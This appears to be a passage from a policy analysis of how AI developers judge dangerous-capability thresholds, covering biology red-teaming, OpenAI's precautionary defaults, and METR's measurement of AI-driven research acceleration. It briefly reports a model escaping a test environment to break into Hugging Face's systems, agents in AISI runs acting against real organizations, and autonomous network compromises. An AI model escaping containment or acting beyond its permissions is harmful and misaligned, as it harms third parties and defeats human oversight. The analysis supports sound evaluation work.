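Whether Mythos 5 crossed the CB-2 threshold depended partly on a recent change to the threshold's definition. Anthropic had rewritten the definition in version 3.3 of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the old wording covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new wording covers only a model that can stand in for scarce specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross. The June card says that Mythos 5 without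 safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the old wording. The same evidence might therefore have led to a different answer a few months earlier, although the old definition also required the potential for damage far beyond that of past catastrophes.

The decision left open which safeguards to use. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5, the version for general use, that pass requests about advanced biology research to a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in August. The change was meant to reduce false alarms, and the filters still covered fields such as virology and toxicology.

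Anthropic published the scale that its expert red-teamers used to rate Mythos 5.1. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts put the model at about the level of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

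Anthropic could base a simple rule on these ratings, since CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists. For example, a model could reach the threshold when half of the experts give it a 4. Anthropic has not stated such a rule, and with so few experts, its details would matter a great deal. If the first two chemistry ratings were both 3, the average of the three would be 2 but the median would be 3.

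In September, Anthropic expanded its list of disqualifying weaknesses from two to four, adding misreporting of published findings and poor technical calibration, such as presenting guesses as firm estimates. Red-teamers had already complained about poor calibration in Mythos 5, but Anthropic didn't list it among the "most disqualifying" weaknesses in the June card. Red-teamers had also caught Mythos 5 inventing citations. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misstated the conclusions of real papers.

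Both additions are relevant because a weapons program that relied on misread papers or made-up estimates would waste a lot of time. But without a fixed list of weaknesses, the developer can cite a new one after a model overcomes an old one, and nobody can say beforehand what a model would have to do to reach CB-2.

Anthropic's stated confidence varied over these months. After the "much less clear" judgment in June, it still had "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1 in September, partly because the red-teamers had used a helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspected had worse weaknesses than the finished model. Three weeks later, Anthropic summarized its decision on Claude Opus 5.5 without saying how confident it was. It wrote that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the disqualifying weaknesses.

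Developers can save work by comparing a new model with earlier ones, a method that is close to a rule. If a model is no more capable than one that fell short of a threshold, it presumably falls short too. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not surpass the company's most capable earlier model. But the argument is weaker when each new model is slightly better than the last, because small gains can add up to a large one. Mythos 5.1, for example, improved modestly on Mythos 5.

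For the November 9 release described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Teams worked on different problems this time, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. Neither figure is comparable with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5, which came from a different task, the crop exercise. Changing the task makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers, but it also prevents Anthropic from building up a record of comparable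 scores.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 and thinks that Anthropic's method usually leads to good decisions. He objects that the company collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", without stating what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### OpenAI's default for doubtful cases

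OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High for biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in making known threats, which is close to Anthropic's CB-1. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI sets "indicator" levels for its automated tests in advance, and a model that reaches one may need closer investigation. As at Anthropic, the tests flag a model by a fixed rule, but people judge whether it has crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

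OpenAI has treated models as having reached its High capability threshold even when it was unsure that they had. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High capability as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

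Under this default rule, OpenAI applies the same safeguards when the evidence is unclear as when a model clearly has the capability, and omits them only if it is prepared to rule the capability out. OpenAI has decided in advance that it would rather apply unnecessary safeguards than omit necessary ones, so it can't use uncertainty alone as a reason to release a model without safeguards. The rule also makes a saturated test less of a problem, because a test that can no longer rule out a capability leads to more caution.

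But taken literally, the "cannot rule out" rule would cover nearly every model, since some doubt always remains. Someone has to decide when that doubt is small enough to ignore. This takes expert judgment, because the rule provides no way to express the doubt as a probability and compare it with a cut-off.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also refers to "treating" models as High. OpenAI treated all three models in the July release, from the flagship Sol to the small and cheap Luna, as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It then chose different safeguards for different models. Sol and Terra, the middle model, have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI found that none of the three had reached Critical in cybersecurity, because in tests they couldn't carry out complete attacks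 on well-defended targets without human help.

Anthropic uses the same default for CB-1. It couldn't rule out the equivalent threshold for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and by June 2026 it was classifying new models as CB-1 "by default" unless it found compelling evidence against doing so. It also treats some of its less powerful models as having CB-1 capabilities. For example, it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

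Anthropic doesn't use the default for CB-2. If it did, Mythos 5 would probably have counted as reaching the threshold, since Anthropic placed it near the border and thought it might already replace experts in a few areas. Instead, the company decided that the model fell short but added safeguards anyway. Part of the explanation may be that a company has more reason to dispute a finding that would require protections it doesn't yet have. Anthropic already had the CB-1 safeguards, so a false alarm about CB-1 added little burden. But the actors who matter most for CB-2 include states that might steal the model, and Anthropic said in June that its protections against them were still under development.

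Google DeepMind also combines fixed alerts with judgment. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs "early warning" tests with an alert threshold. A score above the threshold means a model may reach a dangerous level of ability, which the company calls a critical capability level, before the next round of tests. Internal councils then review the company's plan for responding. In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for the company's first critical capability level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The alert did not settle whether the model had reached that level. A policy like this leaves the final decision to people but uses a fixed alert early, while there is still time to prepare.

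### Reasons for judging the evidence as a whole

Anthropic gives several reasons for not basing the decision on scores alone. Its automated tests are short and cover narrow skills, so they may miss a general improvement that makes biological research more productive. In its experience, models also do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and only people with a lot of scientific and AI expertise can get the best results from them. The low score on the first virology task also supports using judgment, because under a statistical rule, a change in writing style would have counted as a loss of ability.

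The first of these reasons suggests that scores understate the danger, while the next two suggest that they overstate it. The June decision emphasized those two, but both have weaknesses. Anthropic says that most of what it knows about the difference between tests and real work comes from software engineering, and it believes the difference applies to biology too. If so, the company could try to measure the difference and use a formula to adjust for it, but it left the size of the adjustment to judgment. The difficulty of getting good results from a model matters less for CB-2 than for CB-1, because CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that could hire people skilled at using models.

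Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. He thought Anthropic was very probably right that the model was below the thresholds in question, but he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card. His confidence depended on the model not being a big jump from earlier ones, on other organizations' measurements, and on assumptions about tests that the card didn't fully describe.

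The card's case on biological weapons shows what he meant. Anthropic seemed to rely mostly on one text-based uplift trial to rule out the model giving serious help to a moderately resourced state program. The model's result was extremely close to the cut-off, and Greenblatt couldn't tell how much to trust the trial. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, likewise called the decision to keep the model at its existing safety level "non-trivial".

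Greenblatt objects that outsiders can't check the conclusion, which is a problem even if the conclusion is correct. Readers of an overall judgment can see the evidence and the answer but not how much each piece of evidence counted. A published formula with published inputs would let them repeat the calculation and argue about the weights. The 2026 cards partly meet the objection, because they list the evidence for and against CB-2 and identify the weaknesses that decided the matter. But the June decision still relied on Anthropic's general experience with its models, which readers don't share.

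Greenblatt recommended that outsiders review both the biological tests and the conclusion. Outside testing doesn't necessarily include such a review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". For its chemical and biological decision on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic brought in outside experts to red-team the model and grade exercises, but reported no independent assessment of its conclusion that the model fell short of CB-2.

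## What happened when Anthropic set a numerical threshold for automated AI research?

Unlike CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number. The company counts the threshold as met when AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. The worry is that models could speed up work on their own successors until people can no longer follow or control it. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on measurements.

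### The Opus 4.6 staff survey

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 nine months earlier, in February 2026, the company's task-based tests of AI research skills were saturated. These tests score a model on well-defined jobs, such as making a program run faster. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

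It makes sense to ask people who use a model in their own research, because they see it fail at work that no test includes. But Anthropic asked its 16 respondents for an overall verdict, and Einhorn's pathologists did much worse at overall verdicts than at separate observations. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from a much larger staff, a unanimous "no" would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with 17% of the staff disagreeing.

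Anthropic also cited survey results in its February risk report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In an outside assessment in May, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

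A researcher who sees a 1% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague and one who sees a 40% chance may both answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. METR recommended finer answer options and a larger sample. A larger sample would make the result depend less on who happens to reply, but it wouldn't help if most of the staff had the same mistaken impression of the model.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If that answer was to the question about entry-level researchers, then 15 people said no and one didn't answer. This hardly changes the result, but it's an odd mistake in such a small survey.

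Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. Greenblatt had similarly accepted the conclusion of the Opus 4.5 system card, but not the published argument for it.

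Besides criticizing the survey, METR objected that Anthropic's argument was about full automation, while AI could speed up research a great deal before it fully automates anything. A model that can't replace a single researcher might still help all of them work faster. To detect this speedup, a developer has to measure the speed of progress.

### What counts as doubling

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets out two ways to meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic would meet it with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company came to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI responsible for a substantial part of it.

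Pace here means how much the capabilities of Anthropic's models improve in a year. It has doubled if the models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace. For example, if a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year, a rise of 30 points in one year would be a doubling.

The baseline is meant to be the pace of progress with little help from AI. Zinner reports that Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained for an extended period without such help. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI. The historical comparison uses real data, but someone has to decide when AI's help became significant and how long a fast period must last to count.

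Two more conditions have no numerical threshold. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why with a simple calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An AI model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If better methods contribute growth of *s* a year and extra computing power contributes *c*, the total is *s* + *c*. Doubling that total without faster growth in computing power requires methods to contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times their previous contribution. That is 2.5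 times if computing power used to contribute half as much as methods, and 3 times if it contributed equally.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress on methods rises only with the square root of labor, so progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

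The same model shows how misleading a survey of productivity could be. If AI made every researcher four times as productive, methods would improve twice as fast, but the overall pace would rise only by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7. (When Anthropic later published a staff estimate of this kind, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.)

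### The August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated by then, and it still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

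Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator, a measure that changes before the effects reach finished models, implied a factor of 1.97. Since 1.97 is less than 2, Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but it would have been equally true of 1.2, so it gave readers little information. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No estimate of this kind is accurate to within 0.03, so whether it falls just above or just below 2 means very little.

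In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15, the report's cut-off date, posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

Having a number helped METR, which could compare "less than 2" with the private figures and measure the gap between them. It couldn't have done this with the claim that a model was unable to replace a junior researcher. But even with the figure to two decimal places, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had crossed the threshold, so they reported which way they leaned.

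### METR's November assessment

METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use at Anthropic, and held about 15 interviews. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

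The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. The table shows them beside the August figure.

| Estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from a leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
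| AECI since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

METR staff formed the overall judgment in the last row from the index, the interviews and a good deal of confidential evidence, without using a formula. In Meehl's terms, it was a clinical judgment about a numerical threshold. Brinsa notes that most of those who worked on the assessment shared the overall judgment, which implies that some disagreed.

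The estimate had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and at about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) Adding the latest unreleased models brought the estimate to 1.9. Outsiders who track only released models would therefore have seen a smaller acceleration.

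### What the estimate depends on

Anyone who used the same scores and chose the same models, index and earlier period could fit the same two trends and get 1.9. But the result depends heavily on those choices, which can move it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing has changed, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic passed the threshold some time ago.

The baseline may matter most. METR compared the past year with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. If Anthropic had sustained a pace 20% above that average without such help, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. This is plausible because Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speedup, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed an unusually slow earlier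 period as one way its estimate could be too high.

An earlier baseline would push the estimate the other way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress since 2023. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have driven it. They brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The industry could therefore have doubled its pace relative to the older trend without AI doing any of the research.

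Another problem with the index is that METR got a lower figure, 1.4, from an analysis that included every developer's models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR reported two possible explanations without choosing between them. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The 1.9 is suspect under the first explanation, but under the second it may be about right and the comparison with other developers is suspect.

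AECI also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link between its scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. Many of the benchmarks behind it are approaching saturation, the same problem that made the task-based tests uninformative in February. Combining many benchmarks delays this problem, because some will still separate the models after others have stopped.

A trend line can also make a single jump look like a faster pace. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from the released models alone that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued as before, but that the unreleased models rule this out. However, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

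The two patterns are hard to distinguish using only one year's total. METR's trend for the past year rises by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. A one-time jump of 14 points on top of that pace would also produce a yearly total of 29. After a jump, the next year would add only 15 points, whereas a faster trend would add another 29 or more. The difference matters because a question under Anthropic's policy is whether the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration.

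Attributing the change to AI took even more judgment. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably also contributed to the speedup in late 2025. These views are compatible because the factors that first raised the pace may differ from those that keep it high a year later.

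The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, not that AI double the pace by itself, and this difference could decide whether the threshold is met. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's share easily meets the policy's condition. But AI alone has raised the pace only to about 1.72. For AI to double the pace by itself at the same 80% share, the overall factor would have to reach 2.25.

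A cut-off of 2 also doesn't settle how sure Anthropic has to be that the threshold has been met. The best estimate from AECI is slightly below 2, but the 95% interval extends well above it. For CB-1, Anthropic's default is to treat the threshold as met when in doubt. If it had applied that default here, it would have counted the threshold as met in August, when it privately thought a factor above 2 was plausible.

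Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thought that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. That is a fair reading of METR's overall judgment. It is harder to draw the same conclusion from the index alone, especially if the baseline is the fastest earlier pace rather than the average one.

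### Anthropic's two statements in November

Anthropic gave its own answer a few days later, in two documents that seem to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In its prospectus (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public), amended on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

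Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. A company that measures its pace at 1.9 times the baseline and expects to reach 2.3 with models still in development would therefore meet the threshold, although none of its existing models has doubled the pace. Anthropic also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

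Anthropic disagrees with Cotra about what has already happened. It said in the prospectus that the decision was not based on what it had observed from current models, whereas Cotra thinks the observed doubling is enough.

The prospectus changed quickly. Zinner compared three versions:

- **October 26.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
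- **November 2.** It added that this had already happened to it in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 10.** It said that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

The admission about the past is a good argument for counting expectations as evidence. Benchmark scores lag behind the research, which is over by the time anyone can test the model it produced. A company that waits for two clear years of data before declaring a doubling may be two model generations too late. A forecast is the right kind of evidence for a threshold that is supposed to give early warning.

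It is also the kind that depends most on judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's estimate is right, well-informed people greatly underestimated a trend that was already under way. Anthropic's staff have more information than those people had, but that doesn't necessarily make their forecasts accurate.

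Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the decision. According to Zinner, its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to search for insider threats, both human and AI. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

### What Anthropic redacted

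Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material.

The missing material concerns nearly every step that required judgment. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. Readers can therefore see how METR derived 1.9 from AECI but not how it arrived at 80%.

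Publishing all the evidence might not have ended the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. But publication would have let outsiders propose their own interpretations. Because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal, as METR acknowledges.

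METR's independence therefore matters more, and its record there is good but not perfect. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

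The public can't assess the forecast behind the November 10 decision. Anthropic gave METR access to forecasts of a future model's metrics, but Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing them on. The company hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. This is a pity, because a forecast of pace is much easier to check than a finding about CB-2. Anthropic will know within a year or two how fast its models improved. If it published a figure and a date now, along with the index and baseline it plans to use, outsiders could later score the forecast.

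## Does the research apply to AI capability determinations?

Anthropic weighed the evidence as a whole in its 2026 decisions, even when the threshold contained a number. To somebody who knows the research on experts and rules, this looks like the wrong method. The argument against it is short:

1. When rules and experts combine the same evidence to predict an outcome, the rules do as well or better.
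2. A capability determination combines evidence to predict an outcome.
3. Therefore, developers should make capability determinations by rule.

Premise 1 is a fair summary of the older studies and a slightly generous one of the recent medical studies. In all of them, though, the researchers knew the actual outcomes. Burgess knew which parolees had reoffended, and Einhorn knew how long the patients had lived. Grove and Meehl included a study in their review only if it reported how well both kinds of prediction had matched real outcomes. Without outcomes, the two can't be compared for accuracy, so nobody has measured whether rules beat experts at questions whose answers never become known, and applying premise 1 to such questions is an extrapolation.

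Premise 2 fits capability determinations fairly well. Grove and Meehl's review includes medical diagnoses, which, like capability determinations, concern the present rather than the future. A determination also has a short list of possible answers, which Recht says Meehl's argument requires. Much of the evidence is impressionistic, but a formula can include an impression, such as a red-teamer's complaint that a model's plans are too complicated, once somebody has rated it.

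Premise 2 does leave out some interpretation. Before Anthropic can combine evidence about CB-2, someone has to decide what counts as replacing a world-leading specialist, and whether doing so in two narrow fields is enough. Sarbin's clerk didn't face this problem, because the meaning of a grade was already settled.

The conclusion also assumes that a suitable rule exists. Clinicians used to object that they had none for their own clinic. Grove and Meehl accepted this but suggested three ways to get one. A clinic could borrow a rule from elsewhere, compare its own predictions with outcomes in a few hundred cases, or turn its staff's pooled judgments into a rule. AI developers can do only the last of these today. No other field has a tested rule for judging whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and developers have far fewer than a few hundred cases with known outcomes.

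### Too few cases

Suppose developers have made 20 determinations that a model was below a threshold, and all 20 held up. If the method wrongly clears a share *p* of models, and the cases are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If a method makes no mistakes on 20 models, the upper bound on its rate of wrongly clearing models is still about one in seven at the usual 95% confidence level. Reducing that bound to 1% would take about 300 correct determinations in a row. With a single mistake among the 20, the bound would rise to about 22%.

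Even 14% is optimistic. Some of the 20 models were probably so weak that any method would have judged them correctly. If 15 were that weak, the record contains only five real tests, and the upper bound for hard cases is 45%. The hard cases wouldn't be independent either. Mythos 5.1 was only modestly better than Mythos 5, so if Anthropic misjudged the first model near the border, it may well have misjudged the next for the same reason.

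Comparing a rule with a committee is harder still, because only the models on which they disagree can show which is better. Suppose they agree on 16 of 20 models and the rule is right about the other four. If the two methods were equally good, the rule would still be right about all four one time in 16. Goldberg compared his rule with psychologists on 861 profiles, so a gap of eight percentage points was hard to attribute to chance. AI developers could fail to detect a gap that large between two methods for years.

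### What could count as the right answer?

Somebody would also have to establish whether each determination was correct. The criterion could be real incidents, uplift trials, or later and stronger testing.

A real incident is the most convincing proof that a model is dangerous, and there are now several in cybersecurity. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI attackers, lists a spying campaign in late 2025 that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, a model escaped from a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Paubox, an email company that writes about security, OpenAI said its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

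OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity but not Critical. Whether the incident counts against that rating depends on which model did the difficult part and on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target. If the unreleased model did the difficult part, the incident is weak evidence about Sol. Incidents that begin in a laboratory are also an unrepresentative sample. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes another in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, so these runs don't show how released models behave in public use.

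The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model could help someone make a weapon, and the chance that anyone successfully uses it to do so in a given year is 1%. If developers wrongly cleared 20 such models and sold each for a year, there would still be an 82% chance of no incidents.

Safeguards make this worse, because incidents might become rarer while the underlying models become more dangerous. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so 8.5% got through instead of 41%. If the same people made the same requests of both models, each answer that got through from Astra could do nearly five times as much damage as one from Sol without increasing the total damage.

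A related difficulty is that past decisions hide some of the outcomes, as with the prisoners refused parole in Pennsylvania. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Alur and colleagues point to a partial solution, which is to predict something the decision can't change. A doctor who sends a patient home affects later treatment, but not how badly the patient is bleeding at that moment. Likewise, safeguards affect what users can get from a model, but not what the underlying model can do. If the criterion is capability rather than harm, testers can look for it with the safeguards off.

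Uplift trials do this, and they measure something close to what a capability threshold describes. But for dangerous biology, participants have to work on a harmless substitute or a written plan, and somebody still has to decide how much improvement counts as significant help. Developers also already use these trials as evidence for their determinations. If a developer then uses the same trial to check whether its determination was correct, it is partly checking the determination against itself.

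A developer could avoid this by keeping one trial out of the decision. An outside group would run it afterward, with more participants and more time, and the people making the determination would have to commit to it before seeing the results. A small trial would not resolve close cases reliably, though, and a rule and a committee are most likely to differ on those cases.

Later testing is easier to repeat. Testers can return to a model a year after its release with harder tasks, better tools and better prompts. If the model now succeeds, the original finding that it lacked the capability was wrong. If it fails again, the finding has more support but is still unproven. The number of errors found this way is therefore a minimum, and it would also tend to be lower for models that testers had less interest in revisiting.

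### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Later testing has worked best in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software. It expected such networks would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

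AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but planted none in Zero Energy.

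OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. Turning off the safeguards is the right way to run the test for a capability determination.

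The result bears directly on OpenAI's threshold. A model can qualify as Critical in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. AISI watched the models form theories about the network's weaknesses, run experiments and build their own tools until they had broken in, so it didn't have to infer this ability from quiz scores.

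*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside test by the security firm Irregular, was more reassuring. It concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results may not contradict each other, because "hardened" can mean different things. But a developer who had relied on Irregular's result to place GPT-6 Astra below Critical would have had good reason to reconsider after AISI's.

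OpenAI didn't make that mistake. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By November 17 it had decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold, and AISI later said its results supported the rating. This isn't quite independent confirmation, because AISI had tested the model from November 10 to 13 and OpenAI may have known the results when it decided.

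Zero Energy is also an imperfect criterion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists limits that AISI acknowledges. No security team was watching for or responding to intruders, and the network was smaller than most real ones. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do. It also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

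Sol's rating therefore looks right if the criterion is Zero Energy and less certain if the criterion is the Hugging Face incident. A developer could defend almost any record by choosing the criterion after seeing the results, so it would have to choose it beforehand.

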